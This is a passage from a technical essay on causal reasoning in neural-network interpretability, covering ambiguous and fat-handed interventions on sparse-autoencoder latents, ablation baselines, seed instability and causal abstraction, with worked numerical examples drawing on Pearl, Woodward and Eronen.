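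Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, rejects the complaint. On his view, $do(\text{obesity} = x)$ refers to a hypothetical minimal change, not to diet or exercise. The change sets obesity to $x$ and leaves everything else alone, including the processes in the body that respond to obesity. Pearl therefore considers the effect well defined, however imprecise our real methods of changing obesity are, and treats consistency as a theorem about counterfactuals rather than an assumption that some studies violate. He compares obesity to tyre pressure. We can change the pressure only by changing the temperature, volume or amount of gas, all of which have side effects, but it still makes sense to ask how pressure affects the bumpiness of the ride.

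This is convincing about pressure. But Pearl also grants that BMI is a coarse proxy, and that obesity should ideally be a vector of many factors. If $X$ is the full vector, $do(X = x)$ is definite. If $X$ only summarizes the vector, as total cholesterol summarizes HDL and LDL, then "set $X$ to medium" means "choose one of the combinations that make $X$ medium". Pearl also discusses such instructions, for example "paint the wall red or blue", and accepts that without further assumptions they give a range of values instead of one.

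Dong shares Pearl's view that a clumsy intervention doesn't make the effect itself ill-defined, but thinks that some ambiguities are more serious than Pearl allows. The main criticism is of Hernán and Taubman, for running together two different problems. Inconsistent results are a symptom, and they can have two causes:

- The effect itself may be ill-defined, as with total cholesterol and heart disease. Even a perfect intervention on the total would have to pick a combination. The remedy is to stop treating total cholesterol as the cause and use HDL and LDL instead. Adjusting for confounders cannot help, because there is no confounding.
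- The effect may be well defined and the available intervention a poor way of measuring it. If exercise reduces mortality by a route that has nothing to do with weight, a trial of exercise will overstate the benefit of losing weight. One can keep obesity as the cause and try to correct the estimate, for instance by measuring that other route and subtracting it.

Hernán and Taubman show that different interventions on obesity would produce different results, but not which of these is the reason. That depends on whether excess fat tissue harms people in roughly the same way however they acquired it. Dong therefore counts an intervention as well defined only if the effect is determinate under ideal interventions and the actual intervention can be used to measure it with reasonably little ambiguity.

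### "Rome at strength 3"

Many different activations can have a feature at strength 3, just as many combinations of LDL and HDL can give the same total cholesterol. In the earlier example with three dimensions and two latents, the activation was (4, 3, 1) and latent 1 had the value 3.5. If the encoder computes that latent as $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.5)$, then latent 1 equals 3 for every vector whose first coordinate is 3.5, whatever the other two coordinates are. In GPT-2 small, fixing one latent at a positive value leaves 767 of the 768 dimensions free.

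Most of those vectors are irrelevant because they differ in things that nobody would count as part of the feature. For example, patching in an activation from a recipe would change nearly everything else too, even if the activation had the right value on latent 1. The fair comparison is between vectors that differ only in how they realise the feature.

Even these can disagree. Suppose a network represents Rome with two coordinates, $a$ for the modern city and $b$ for the ancient empire, and a latent equals their sum. On some prompt, later layers raise the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris" by $2a + 0.5b$. A latent value of 3 could be $(3, 0)$, which raises the difference by 6, or $(0, 3)$, which raises it by 1.5, or anything in between. If the later layers computed $a + b$ instead, every combination would raise it by 3, and the latent would be as good a cause as total cholesterol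 in the second example.

Editing a latent always moves the activation along that latent's decoder direction, so it changes $a$ and $b$ in a fixed ratio. Repeating the edit on ten thousand prompts can give a very precise estimate of the effect of changing them in that ratio.

Pearl's idea of a "minimal" change may not single out the right vector. The shortest change that brings a latent to 3 is along the direction the encoder reads, while the error-kept edit is along the decoder's direction, and the two generally differ. It's also not obvious that Euclidean length is the right measure of how small a change is.

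According to VanderWeele (2018), hypothetical interventions are ambiguous when we don't specify enough of the state of the world, at least as it bears on the outcome. In a network, we can specify the version of an intervention by giving the edited vector, but it is harder to show that other versions would produce the same outcome.

Dong's two diagnoses call for different repairs here too. If $a$ and $b$ have different effects, improving the edit to "Rome" won't help, and the paper should make separate claims about the city and the empire. If the edit changed the third coordinate by accident, the claim about Rome may be fine, but the edit needs fixing. Dong also discusses ambiguity that no experiment can settle, because people disagree about what a concept includes. The main example is race, where an intervention would change different things depending on whether race is a matter of genes,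 ancestry or upbringing. Whether the Rome feature includes the ancient empire is a milder case, and the researcher has to decide which meaning to use and state it.

Some ambiguity is tolerable because coarse variables are easier to measure and cover more cases. Dong would drop a coarse variable only when its ambiguity outweighs these advantages.

### What counts as absent

Like "present at strength 3", "absent" is ambiguous, because a ReLU encoder returns zero for every input below its threshold. In the example, latent 1 is zero at (0.5, 3, 1), where the error-kept edit ends up, and also at (0, 3, 1) and (−20, 3, 1).

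Researchers use at least four replacements for the missing output of an attention head or MLP: zero, the average over a dataset, the value from another prompt (resampling), or an optimised constant. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, describes finding the optimised constant by starting from the average and using gradient descent to minimise the network's loss on the task.

The conventions disagree in this made-up case. A component outputs $v$, which is 2 on half of all prompts and 6 on the other half, and the network's answer is $y = \text{ReLU}(v - 3)$. The current prompt has $v = 6$, so $y = 3$. For simplicity, we define the optimised constant as the one that minimises the average squared change in $y$.

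| Replacement | New $v$ | New $y$ | Drop in $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Average | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Resampled | 2 or 6 | 0 or 3 | 3 or 0, on average 1.5 |
| Optimised | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

All of these are legitimate choices, but they change different things. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average and the deviation from that average on the current prompt. Zeroing the output removes both parts, so it shows what happens when the head contributes nothing at all. Replacing the output with its average removes only the deviation, which is the part specific to this prompt. Resampling inserts information from another prompt, which can push the network toward a different answer. For example, if a researcher tries to remove Rome by copying the city latents from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the edit may also add Paris.

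Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared replacing activations with zero and replacing them with their average in five language models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of six tasks, such as addition and multiple-choice science questions, they found the heads and MLPs that seemed to matter most, removed them using each method, and measured the fall in accuracy on that task and on the others. Across 180 combinations of model and tasks, the falls under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97. When they removed individual MLP neurons instead, the correlation was 0.80 or 0.86, depending on how they had chosen the neurons. The average falls were also close.

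That is reassuring for anyone who has zeroed whole components, but the comparison doesn't cover resampled values, optimised values or SAE latents. Latents may not behave like whole components, since the figures for neurons were lower. However, zero is a more natural value for a latent than for a head, because most latents are zero on most tokens.

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found a far worse disagreement, even though both edits used zeros. In each layer, GPT-2 small joins the outputs of 12 heads end to end and then mixes them with a matrix. Zeroing a head's slice *before* the mixing removes that head. Some existing code that Huang audited zeroed a slice of the same size *after* the mixing, which removes an arbitrary part of every head's contribution. On a simple copying task, the 144 heads' measured effects under the two edits had a correlation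 of 0.057, and no head was among the five most important under both.

Treating these as two versions of "head absent" and reporting the average would be wrong, because the edit after the mixing doesn't remove a head. This is Dong's case of a poor measurement of an effect that may be well defined. But the researcher whose code contained the error presumably thought the edit removed a head, and a comparison with any other way of removing it would have shown that something was wrong.

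### Sparse autoencoders from different seeds

SAEs add another source of versions because their training starts from random weights, and a different random seed gives a different set of latents. Two SAEs may each have a latent that people would label "Rome", but with slightly different decoder directions.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2. The data and its order were the same every time, so the SAEs differed only in their starting weights. They counted two latents as a match if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they had a match in at least 95% of the other SAEs. About 10% were unstable, with a match in at most 5% of them. Much longer training reduced the unstable share only slightly, to about 8%. SAEs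 with the older ReLU design and a penalty on active latents had almost no unstable latents, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately.

A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, which is a lenient standard for a match if the goal is to make the same edit twice. Moving an activation 3 units along one direction moves it 2.1 units along the other and 2.1 units at right angles to it. Many matches are presumably much closer than this minimum, but a latent can count as stable and still produce noticeably different edits in different SAEs.

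Unstable latents often have nothing to be compared with. Gerasimov and colleagues found that these latents matter less on average. Removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to compensate for their being active less often, still raised the network's loss much less. Unstable latents also tended to respond to superficial things such as fragments of words. This is somewhat reassuring, but the experiment removed latents at random. Researchers usually write about a latent because it had a striking effect, so the average effect of random latents is weak evidence about the effects of those they write about.

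An unstable latent is not necessarily noise. The unstable latents of one SAE lie mostly in the same subspace as those of another, which suggests that the SAEs find the same region but divide it up differently. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, made from 80 features pointing in generic directions and 20 crowded into a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed. They recovered the other 20 only about a quarter of the time, although they tended to find the region those features lay in.

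When this is the explanation, a claim about the plane could hold across seeds even though a claim about one direction in it would not. But the shared region in GPT-2 has an effective dimension of about 60% of the full 768, so identifying it rules out few directions. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that their results don't prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

### Reporting the spread

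VanderWeele and Hernan's condition for ignoring versions translates directly into a test. Let $f(x)$ be the researcher's measure of how strongly an activation $x$ represents the feature, and let $y(x)$ be the network's output on a given prompt when the layer holds $x$. The feature has a determinate effect at strength $v$ if, for activations that are the same in every respect outside the feature,

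$$f(x^{(1)}) = f(x^{(2)}) = v \quad \text{implies} \quad y(x^{(1)}) = y(x^{(2)})$$

Researchers can't check every pair of vectors, but they can easily check a few. They can represent the same feature value with several different activations and report the smallest, largest and average effects. Ways to vary the activation include using the matching latents of SAEs trained from other seeds, different replacement values for "absent", and a direction found without an SAE, such as the difference between average activations on two sets of prompts.

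Suppose that, on the prompt where the unedited network prefers "Rome" to "Paris" by 2.08 logits, removing Rome in four different ways leaves differences of −0.4, −0.2, −0.5 and −0.3. The spread is 0.3 and the effect is around 2.4, so the choice of edit hardly matters. If the results were instead 1.9, −0.5, 0.8 and −0.3, only two of the four edits would put "Paris" ahead. "Removing Rome changes the answer" would then be true only of particular edits, and the paper should name them.

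The condition applies to each individual case, not to the average, so the versions must be compared on each prompt. Suppose one version lowers the logit difference by 3 on prompt A and by 1 on prompt B, while another lowers it by 1 on A and by 3 on B. Both lower it by 2 on average, but their effects differ on each prompt.

Strengths are also hard to match across SAEs. A value of 3 in one SAE need not mean the same as 3 in another, since decoder directions can differ in length and encoders can shrink values by different amounts. One option is to set each latent to the same percentile of the values it takes on ordinary text. Without some such adjustment, part of the spread will come from differences in intervention strength.

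When the spread is large, the difference between two of the vectors, $x^{(1)} - x^{(2)}$, can help explain why. Both vectors have the feature at the same strength, but something in their difference changes the answer. If that something is part of the feature as the researcher defined it, the feature needs to be split, as total cholesterol did. Otherwise, at least one of the edits was faulty.

A small spread is good evidence that, for this output and these prompts, the effect doesn't depend on which of the tested versions one chooses. It is weaker evidence about untested versions, especially if the tested ones are similar. SAEs that share an architecture and training data will probably share many of their errors, so ten seeds provide much weaker evidence than ten independent methods. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights and found that few latents were stable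 across seeds, so SAE training doesn't automatically produce stable latents.

Agreement between versions of an intervention also can't rule out a fault they all share. When Li and Subramani removed components, the damage was similar whether they replaced the components' values with zeros or averages. But with one of their two methods for choosing components, removing those chosen for a task hurt performance on it barely more than removing those chosen for a different task. The difference was 0.7 percentage points with zeros and 1.6 with averages, so neither result showed that the components were specific to the task.

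Versions might even agree for a reason unrelated to what they removed. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) replaced the output of single blocks in an image classifier with its average. They then repeated each edit with its entries shuffled, so that it had the same size and location but no longer matched what the block had computed. In the smallest MambaVision model, the real edits lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled edits lowered it by almost exactly as much, with a mean difference across blocks of between −0.044 and +0.016 points (90% interval). So most of the damage came from disturbing the network at that place by that amount.

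In another image model, DeiT-Small, the real edits were worse than shuffled ones by up to 4.2 points, so the check can detect when an edit's content matters. In MambaVision, removing all blocks of one type at once did far more damage than the single removals added together, and far more than shuffled edits to the same blocks, so those blocks do affect the model's performance. A similar control for a latent would move the activation by the same distance in a shuffled direction. If the network then drops "Rome" just as often, several versions of "removing Rome" could agree perfectly without providing any evidence about Rome.

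## Fat-handed interventions: edits that change more than one cause

Patching in a reconstruction with the Rome latent set to zero removes both that latent's contribution and the reconstruction error, which is the part of the original activation that the reconstruction fails to capture. If the network then stops answering "Rome", either change could be the cause. Philosophers call this kind of intervention fat-handed because it changes more than one possible cause at once.

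### What counts as fat-handed

In *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, Krickel quotes Woodward's definition of a fat-handed intervention. An intervention on $X$ is meant to affect the outcome $Y$ by a route through $X$. It is fat-handed if it also changes "other variables that are not on this route and that affect Y".

An edit isn't fat-handed just because it changes variables on the path from its target to the outcome $Y$. An edit at layer 10 alters nearly every activation in the later layers, but those changes are how the edit affects the output. Changes that make no difference to $Y$ don't make an edit fat-handed either, so an edit can be fat-handed for one outcome and not for another. If zeroing the Rome latent also damages the network's grammar, that matters for cross-entropy, but perhaps not for the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris".

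Baumgartner and Gebharter's *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* uses a looser definition, in which a fat-handed intervention influences its outcome along two or more causal paths. Taken literally, this would cover almost every edit to a transformer, since the residual stream carries a change to all later sublayers. Woodward's definition is more useful here because it depends on whether any path from the intervention to the outcome avoids $X$.

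In *The Similarity of Causal Inference in Experimental and Non-Experimental Studies*, Scheines distinguishes two forms of fat-handed intervention. In the first, the intervention acts directly on $Y$, which invalidates the inference. In the second, it acts on another cause, $Z$, and the inference can sometimes still be made by checking whether $X$ and $Y$ remain associated when $Z$ is held constant. Dropping the reconstruction error is the second form, because the edit changes an activation and does not directly change the output.

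This solution works only if $X$ and $Z$ sometimes vary separately. If an experiment compares only the untouched network with the edited reconstruction, the latent and the error always change together, and no analysis of those two runs can separate their effects. The researcher needs another run in which only one of them has changed, which is easy to arrange in a network.

### Ambiguity, biased assignment and soft interventions

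An intervention is ambiguous if its target is not well defined, and fat-handed if the edit used to reach the target also changes other causes. Dong notes that the effect of total cholesterol stays ambiguous even without confounding or random error. If exactly one value of one coordinate counts as "Rome absent", the target is definite, but setting the coordinate to that value while dropping the reconstruction error is still fat-handed.

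Scheines also distinguishes fat-handedness from treatment bias, the confounding that arises if, for example, a researcher edits only prompts about Italy. Choosing prompts at random would fix treatment bias but not fat-handedness, because a fat-handed edit leaves out the reconstruction error on every edited prompt.

A soft intervention need not be fat-handed either. In *Interventions and Causal Inference*, Eberhardt and Scheines contrast soft interventions with hard ones, which cut their target off from its usual causes. A hard intervention $I$ on $X$ replaces $P(X \mid \text{causes of } X)$ with $P(X \mid I)$, while a soft one replaces it with $P(X \mid \text{causes of } X, I)$. Both act directly only on $X$.

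In a linear system, a soft intervention can measure an effect perfectly well. Say the intervention raises $X$ by $\alpha$, and each unit of $X$ raises $Y$ by $\beta$. Then $Y$ rises by $\alpha\beta$, and dividing by $\alpha$ gives $\beta$. Scheines points out that this works even if $X$ and $Y$ share a hidden common cause. But if the intervention is fat-handed and also raises another cause $Z$ by $\delta$, each unit of which raises $Y$ by $\gamma$, the same calculation gives

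$$\frac{\alpha\beta + \delta\gamma}{\alpha} = \beta + \frac{\delta\gamma}{\alpha}$$

Suppose a steering vector adds 2 units of a feature that contributes 3 logits per unit, and also 1 unit of something else that contributes 4 logits. A researcher who attributed the whole 10-logit change to the feature would estimate its effect as 5 logits per unit instead of 3.

Soft interventions can even have an advantage when the causal structure is unknown, because they leave the links into the target intact. For $N$ variables, Eberhardt and Scheines show that a single experiment with independent soft interventions on several variables is enough to recover the structure, whereas hard interventions take $\log_2 N + 1$ experiments, or about 11 for 1,000 variables. The result assumes no hidden common causes, feedback loops or paths that exactly cancel, and it ignores sampling error. Soft interventions also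 need more statistical tests and therefore more data. Eberhardt and Scheines warn that their results don't hold in general for fat-handed interventions, which change two variables in a correlated way.

### Eronen's argument about psychology

Eronen and Bringmann (2021), in *The Theory Crisis in Psychology*, argue that fat-handed interventions help explain why psychology has so few good theories. Psychologists can't change a thought or feeling directly, so they use instructions, tasks or other stimuli, which tend to change several mental states at once. For example, nobody currently knows how to make people feel a loss of control without also changing their motivation, attention or anxiety.

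Their main example is ego depletion, the idea that self-control draws on a limited resource. In a typical experiment, people who have had to resist eating cookies are supposed to do worse on a difficult puzzle afterwards. Resisting cookies may use up self-control, but it may also make people angry or less motivated, and either could hurt their performance. One rival theory explains the effect by motivation and attention, with no resource at all. (The effect itself may not exist. A replication across many laboratories found a difference of only 0.04 standard deviations.)

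Checking what an intervention changed is also hard, because psychologists measure mental states indirectly, through self-reports and behaviour. In one of the most widely used tasks meant to deplete self-control, people cross out letters according to complicated rules. When researchers later tested this task systematically, they found no evidence that it affected self-control.

Eronen and Bringmann object to claims that one mental state causes another, not to experiments that change something external, such as a drug or an image, and measure its psychological effects. The same distinction applies to networks. A prompt is easy to change cleanly, but doing so changes many internal properties at once, so the resulting change in the answer is poor evidence about any one of them.

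Eronen's earlier conference paper, *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions* (2018), raised two further problems. First, psychological interventions are likely to be soft as well as fat-handed, and at the time there were no conceptual tools for drawing causal conclusions from interventions with both faults. Second, psychologists can realistically hold confounders fixed only across groups, and group averages don't support conclusions about individuals.

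Much of this doesn't apply to networks. Researchers can rerun the same prompt, so they don't need group averages, and they can overwrite an activation completely, so their edits don't have to be soft. Most importantly, every activation can be read before and after the edit. If a researcher zeroes latent $i$ inside the reconstruction, the exact change to the activation is

$$D(z') - x = -z_i d_i - e$$

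The first term is the intended change and the second is a side effect. Because the researcher knows the side effect exactly, they can undo it by adding $e$ back. A psychologist has no comparable way to remove the anger caused by refusing someone a cookie.

But knowing which numbers changed is not enough to know which features changed. In GPT-2 small, $e$ is a list of 768 unlabeled numbers. The intended change is no easier to interpret, because $d_i$ may overlap with directions that carry other properties.

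Researchers can partly check for such overlap by running the edited activation through the encoder again. Let $w_j$ be the direction that the encoder reads for latent $j$. An error-kept edit to latent $i$ changes the input to latent $j$'s ReLU by

$$(z'_i - z_i)(w_j \cdot d_i)$$

If the edit takes latent $i$ from 10 to 0 and the dot product is 0.2, the input to latent $j$ falls by 2, which may be enough to switch it off. The drop suggests that the edit may have removed something besides Rome, but doesn't prove it, because the encoder isn't part of the network and later layers may read the activation along other directions.

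*Causal complexity and psychological measurement* (Eronen, 2024) bears on whether the latent measures Rome at all. It proposes, as a minimal condition, that an outcome is a valid measure of something only if that thing causes the outcome. The paper's example is "impaired concentration", which patients may use for a blank mind, intrusive thoughts or drifting off topic. If these have different causes and effects, a questionnaire score may respond to one of them even though no single state of impaired concentration causes the score. Statistical techniques such as factor analysis don't settle how many distinct states there are, because different causal structures can fit the same answers equally well.

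A latent easily passes this test as a measure of the activation, since the encoder computes it from the activation. It is much less clear that the latent measures Rome, because it might respond to the modern city on some prompts, to the ancient empire on others, and to Italian spelling on a few more. So Eronen's worry about manipulation carries over to features, because one edit can still change several of them. The worry about measurement carries over only in part, because researchers can observe the whole activation but have not interpreted much of it.

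### Changing a whole without changing its parts

A better tool can remove some fat-handedness, but not all of it, because changing a whole always means changing at least one of its parts.

Baumgartner and Gebharter raise this problem for the philosopher Carl Craver's influential account of mechanisms, which says that a part is relevant to what the whole does if one can change either by intervening on the other. Baumgartner and Gebharter's example is the mimosa, a plant whose leaves move when touched. The movement consists of events in certain cells, which release potassium ions, lose pressure and collapse.

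The leaves can't move unless something in those cells changes, so anything that causes the movement must also change at least one part. On the usual view, the movement doesn't *cause* the events in the cells, because it is made up of them. The touch must therefore affect the cells by a route that doesn't go through the movement, and Woodward's original definition of an intervention rules out such routes. So nobody can intervene on the movement with respect to the cells. By Craver's test, the cells would then be irrelevant to the movement, which is absurd.

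The reverse doesn't follow. Someone might change the cells without affecting the movement, because the whole depends on the parts and not the other way round.

An edit to the Rome feature has the same problem, because it can affect the answer only by changing the activation that carries the feature. If a proper intervention had to leave that activation unchanged, no feature would ever count as a cause.

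Woodward replies by exempting such routes, and Dong follows him. In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011), Woodward set out a framework for cases where one variable *supervenes* on others, meaning that it can't change unless at least one of them does. As Baumgartner and Gebharter reconstruct this framework, the experimenter also doesn't need to hold fixed the variables on which $X$ supervenes. In *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* (2022), Woodward argued that an intervention on an upper-level variable simultaneously changes whatever realises it, in a way that fits the new value, so the realiser is not a confounder.

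The exemption creates a problem when the outcome is one of the parts. Touching the mimosa now counts as an intervention on its movement, and the cells change, so the movement appears to cause the changes in the cells. By the same reasoning, the changes in the cells appear to cause the movement. Baumgartner and Gebharter avoid this by requiring that at least one possible intervention on a cause changes the effect strictly after it changes the cause. The movement and the events in the cells overlap in time, so neither counts as a cause of the other.

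That leaves them with a problem about evidence, because if every intervention on the movement also acts on the cells, the two will change together whether or not the cells make up the movement. They suggest looking at many different causes of the movement. If these causes just happened to affect both, we would expect to eventually find one that moved the leaves without affecting the cells. If we never do, the best explanation is that the cells make up the movement. This evidence is inductive, so the next intervention could always overturn the conclusion.

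Krickel doubts that this picks out the right parts. Suppose someone stops a moving car by smashing it with a huge hammer, which also destroys the windshield. The windshield isn't part of what makes the car drive. But Baumgartner and Gebharter's criterion applies to a *set* of parts and requires only that each intervention on the car's driving change at least one of them. A set that meets this requirement still meets it when the windshield is added. According to Krickel, Felipe Romero's stricter version, in *Why there isn’t inter-level causation in mechanisms* (2015), also requires every intervention on a part to change the whole. This excludes the windshield, but also any genuine part that can vary a little without affecting the whole.

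Krickel instead divides the whole into stages. When a mouse searches a pool for a hidden platform, its turn to the left may cause activity in its hippocampus, which may later cause it to find the platform. The turn and the discovery are stages of the search, and the activity is a part of it, but all three are distinct events at different times. The earlier ones can therefore cause the later ones in the ordinary way, while the search as a whole doesn't cause its own parts.

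A network's layers provide similar stages. The Rome feature at layer 10 can cause a change at layer 14 or in the answer, but it doesn't cause the activation at layer 10. Interpretability claims are nearly always about such later effects, so researchers can accept Woodward's exemption without deciding whether wholes and parts cause each other.

The exemption doesn't cover the reconstruction error. A feature can't change unless the activation that carries it changes, but it can change while $e$ stays the same, as in an error-kept edit. Full substitution, by contrast, removes $e$ while keeping the contribution of every latent. The definition $e = x - D(z)$ relates the error to the latents, but it doesn't force $e$ to change when a latent does, because $x$ can change instead. Dropping the error is therefore an avoidable side effect, at least if the feature lies wholly in the latents.

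### The choice of baseline

An obvious remedy is to drop the error from both runs, comparing the edited reconstruction with the unedited one. In a made-up network, this can give the wrong answer. Let $a$ be the feature and $e$ the strength of whatever the SAE misses, and let the output be

$$y = \text{ReLU}(a + 2e - 1)$$

On the prompt in question, both $a$ and $e$ are naturally 1. The SAE captures $a$ perfectly and misses $e$ entirely, so full substitution sets $e$ to 0. The four combinations give these outputs:

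| | Error kept ($e = 1$) | Error dropped ($e = 0$) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present ($a = 1$) | 2 | 0 |
| Feature zeroed ($a = 0$) | 1 | 0 |

A researcher could report any of three effects for zeroing the feature. Keeping the error and comparing with the clean run gives $1 - 2 = -1$. Using the edited reconstruction without the error and comparing with the clean run gives $0 - 2 = -2$. Comparing that same edited reconstruction with the unedited reconstruction gives $0 - 0 = 0$.

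The −2 is the fat-handed result, because it includes the effect of dropping the error. How much of it is due to the error is unclear, because the split depends on the order of removal. If the error is removed first, it accounts for the full −2 and the feature for nothing, but if the feature is removed first, each accounts for −1.

The zero is more surprising, since that comparison treats the error identically in both runs. But without the error, the input to the ReLU is already 0, so zeroing the feature can't lower the output further. Dropping the error has hidden the effect that the feature has on the output in the clean network.

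Without the ReLU, the first row of the table would be 2 and 0, and the second would be 1 and −1. The error-kept edit and the comparison between the two reconstructions would both give −1. Only the mismatched comparison would still give a wrong answer, −3.

In general, the two sound-looking designs agree when

$$y(0, 1) - y(1, 1) = y(0, 0) - y(1, 0)$$

where the first number in each bracket is $a$ and the second is $e$. This holds if the output is a sum of one term that depends only on $a$ and another that depends only on $e$. So a shared baseline removes the effect of the error only if the feature and the error don't interact.

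An interaction between the feature and the error can also create an effect. Suppose the output were $\text{ReLU}(a - 2e + 1)$. With the error kept, the output would be 0 with or without the feature. In the reconstruction, zeroing the feature would lower the output from 2 to 1. The researcher would report an effect that the feature doesn't have on this prompt in the clean network.

The latents and the error can interact in many parts of a real network. MLPs are nonlinear, and so is the way attention heads choose which positions to read. Most language models also rescale the residual stream before each sublayer to keep its size roughly constant. If the latents contribute 4 units in one direction and the error contributes 3 at right angles to it, the total length is 5, and rescaling to length 1 leaves 0.8 in the latents' direction. Without the error, rescaling leaves 1. Removing the error therefore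 strengthens the signal that later layers receive from the latents, even though the latents are unchanged.

The comparison between reconstructions is still a valid experiment, but it measures the feature's effect in a network running on reconstructions. For a claim about the unedited network, an edit that keeps the reconstruction error is better, because the error is part of that network's activations.

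Running all four combinations would be better still, and it takes only two more runs than a single comparison. If the two columns show the same effect, the choice of baseline doesn't matter on that prompt. If they differ, the paper should report the difference, because the latent's effect then depends on something the SAE doesn't capture.

### What can go wrong when the error is kept

The error-kept edit avoids one kind of fat-handedness, but it assumes that $e$ contains none of the feature. Shrinkage alone makes this doubtful. In the three-dimensional example, it left 0.5 units along the latent's direction. If that direction represents Rome and later layers output "Rome" whenever there are more than 0.4 units along it, the edit won't change the answer, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the feature.

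The amount of the feature left behind can also vary from prompt to prompt. The edit is then a hard intervention on the latent, which it always sets to zero, but a soft intervention on the feature, which still partly depends on the prompt.

One could instead remove everything along the latent's direction, whether it came from the latent or the error. In the example, this gives (0, 3, 1), with no Rome left. But in a real SAE the latents' directions overlap, so removing more of the feature can make the edit more fat-handed. If another latent has a value of 10 and its unit-length direction has a cosine of 0.3 with the Rome direction, it contributes 3 units along that direction, which this edit would also delete.

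Part of the feature could also lie in the error along a completely different direction, where neither method would touch it. To see what difference this makes, suppose that $a$ and $e$ always occur together in the made-up network, so that on ordinary text both are 1 or both are 0. There are two ways to explain this:

- $e$ might be the other half of the Rome feature, which the SAE failed to capture. Removing Rome then means removing both, and the true effect is −2. The error-kept edit finds only half of it.
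- $e$ might be a separate property that tends to accompany Rome, such as that the answer should be an Italian city. The effect of Rome alone is then −1, as the error-kept edit says, and −2 is too large.

The four outputs are the same under both explanations, so they can't show which is right. The researcher needs evidence about what the error contains, and could look at the error on a prompt about Milan Cathedral. If the missing component is just as strong there, it probably has more to do with Italy than with Rome. If it appears only on prompts about Rome, it is more plausible to count it as part of the feature.

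Under either explanation, the error-kept edit produces $a = 0$ with $e = 1$, a combination that never occurs on ordinary text. An intervention is meant to break the usual connection between two causes, so this isn't automatically a fault. But later layers may respond to the mismatch itself, in a way that neither $a$ nor $e$ would produce on ordinary inputs.

Researchers usually get a more natural error from another prompt. For instance, they could zero the Rome latent on the Colosseum prompt and replace $e$ with the error from the Milan prompt. That error occurs naturally without Rome, but it may also contain information about Milan, so this edit could be fat-handed in a new way. Swapping all the latents too would be ordinary activation patching, which doesn't isolate the effect of any one latent.

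A sensible compromise is to run the edit with the old error and again with errors from several matched prompts that lack the feature. If the answer changes by about the same amount each time, the change probably doesn't depend much on which error accompanies the zeroed latent. If the change varies widely, the researcher can report the result of each edit but shouldn't present any one result as the effect of Rome.

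## When a feature can stand as a causal variable

Repeating an edit with several reconstruction errors, or with several versions of "Rome absent", tests whether the network's answer depends on details that the label "Rome" leaves out. If the answer never depends on them, a researcher can treat Rome as a variable in a much simpler model and predict the network's answers without using the 768 numbers behind it. The theory of causal abstraction defines exactly when such a model is correct.

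### Two routes to the same result

The theory compares a low-level causal model $L$, here the network, with a simpler high-level model $H$. A map $\tau$ translates states of the network into states of the simpler model, and a map $\omega$ does the same for interventions. $H$ is accurate if, for every allowed intervention $i$,

$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

Suppose we edit the network, run it and translate the result into the variables of a simpler causal model. We must get the same result if we instead translate the edit, apply it to the simpler model and run that model. Paul Rubenstein and others introduced this condition in 2017 as "exact transformation", and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues adapted it to neural networks in *Causal Abstraction* (2023).

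In a small example network, the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are whole numbers from 0 to 5. Two hidden neurons copy them, so $h_1 = x_1$ and $h_2 = x_2$, and the output $y$ is 1 if $h_1 + h_2 > 5$ and 0 otherwise. No single neuron holds the sum. The simpler model has a variable $S = x_1 + x_2$ and outputs 1 if $S > 5$ and 0 otherwise. The map sets $S$ to $h_1 + h_2$ and leaves the inputs and output unchanged.

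Suppose we overwrite the hidden neurons with (4, 3) on the input (2, 1). The network outputs 1, and the map translates its state to $S = 7$ with output 1. If we instead translate the edit first, it becomes "set $S$ to 7", and the simpler model also outputs 1.

The vector (2, 5) also counts as $S = 7$, so the condition requires it to give the same output. Stated exactly, the earlier requirement of a determinate effect is that all allowed activations that $\tau$ translates to the same high-level value must have the same high-level effect. If the network instead compared $2h_1 + 0.5h_2$ with 5, (5, 1) would give an output of 1 and (1, 5) an output of 0. Setting $S$ to 6 would then have no single effect, so the sum could not stand as a causal variable.

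Some edits have no translation at all. Overwriting only $h_1$ doesn't set $S$ to anything, because the sum still depends on $h_2$.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that an exact transformation also does not specify where in the network each high-level variable is. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern's stricter notion, constructive abstraction (2019), gives each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables. In the example, the group for $S$ is the two hidden neurons.

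### Which interventions to allow

The condition covers only the allowed interventions, and the verdict can depend on which those are. Let us add a hidden pathway to the network, so that it outputs 1 if

$$h_1 + h_2 - 10\,\text{ReLU}(h_1 - 5) > 5$$

The new term is zero on every ordinary input, because $h_1$ never exceeds 5. Here are three ways to set the sum to 7:

| Hidden neurons | Does any input produce this? | Simpler model's output | Network's output |
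|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| (−1, 8) | No | 1 | 1 |
| (7, 0) | No | 1 | 0 |

The simpler model is exactly right if only activations that some input produces are allowed, but wrong if every vector is allowed, because (7, 0) has the wrong effect. The vector (−1, 8) is also divergent, but it is harmless.

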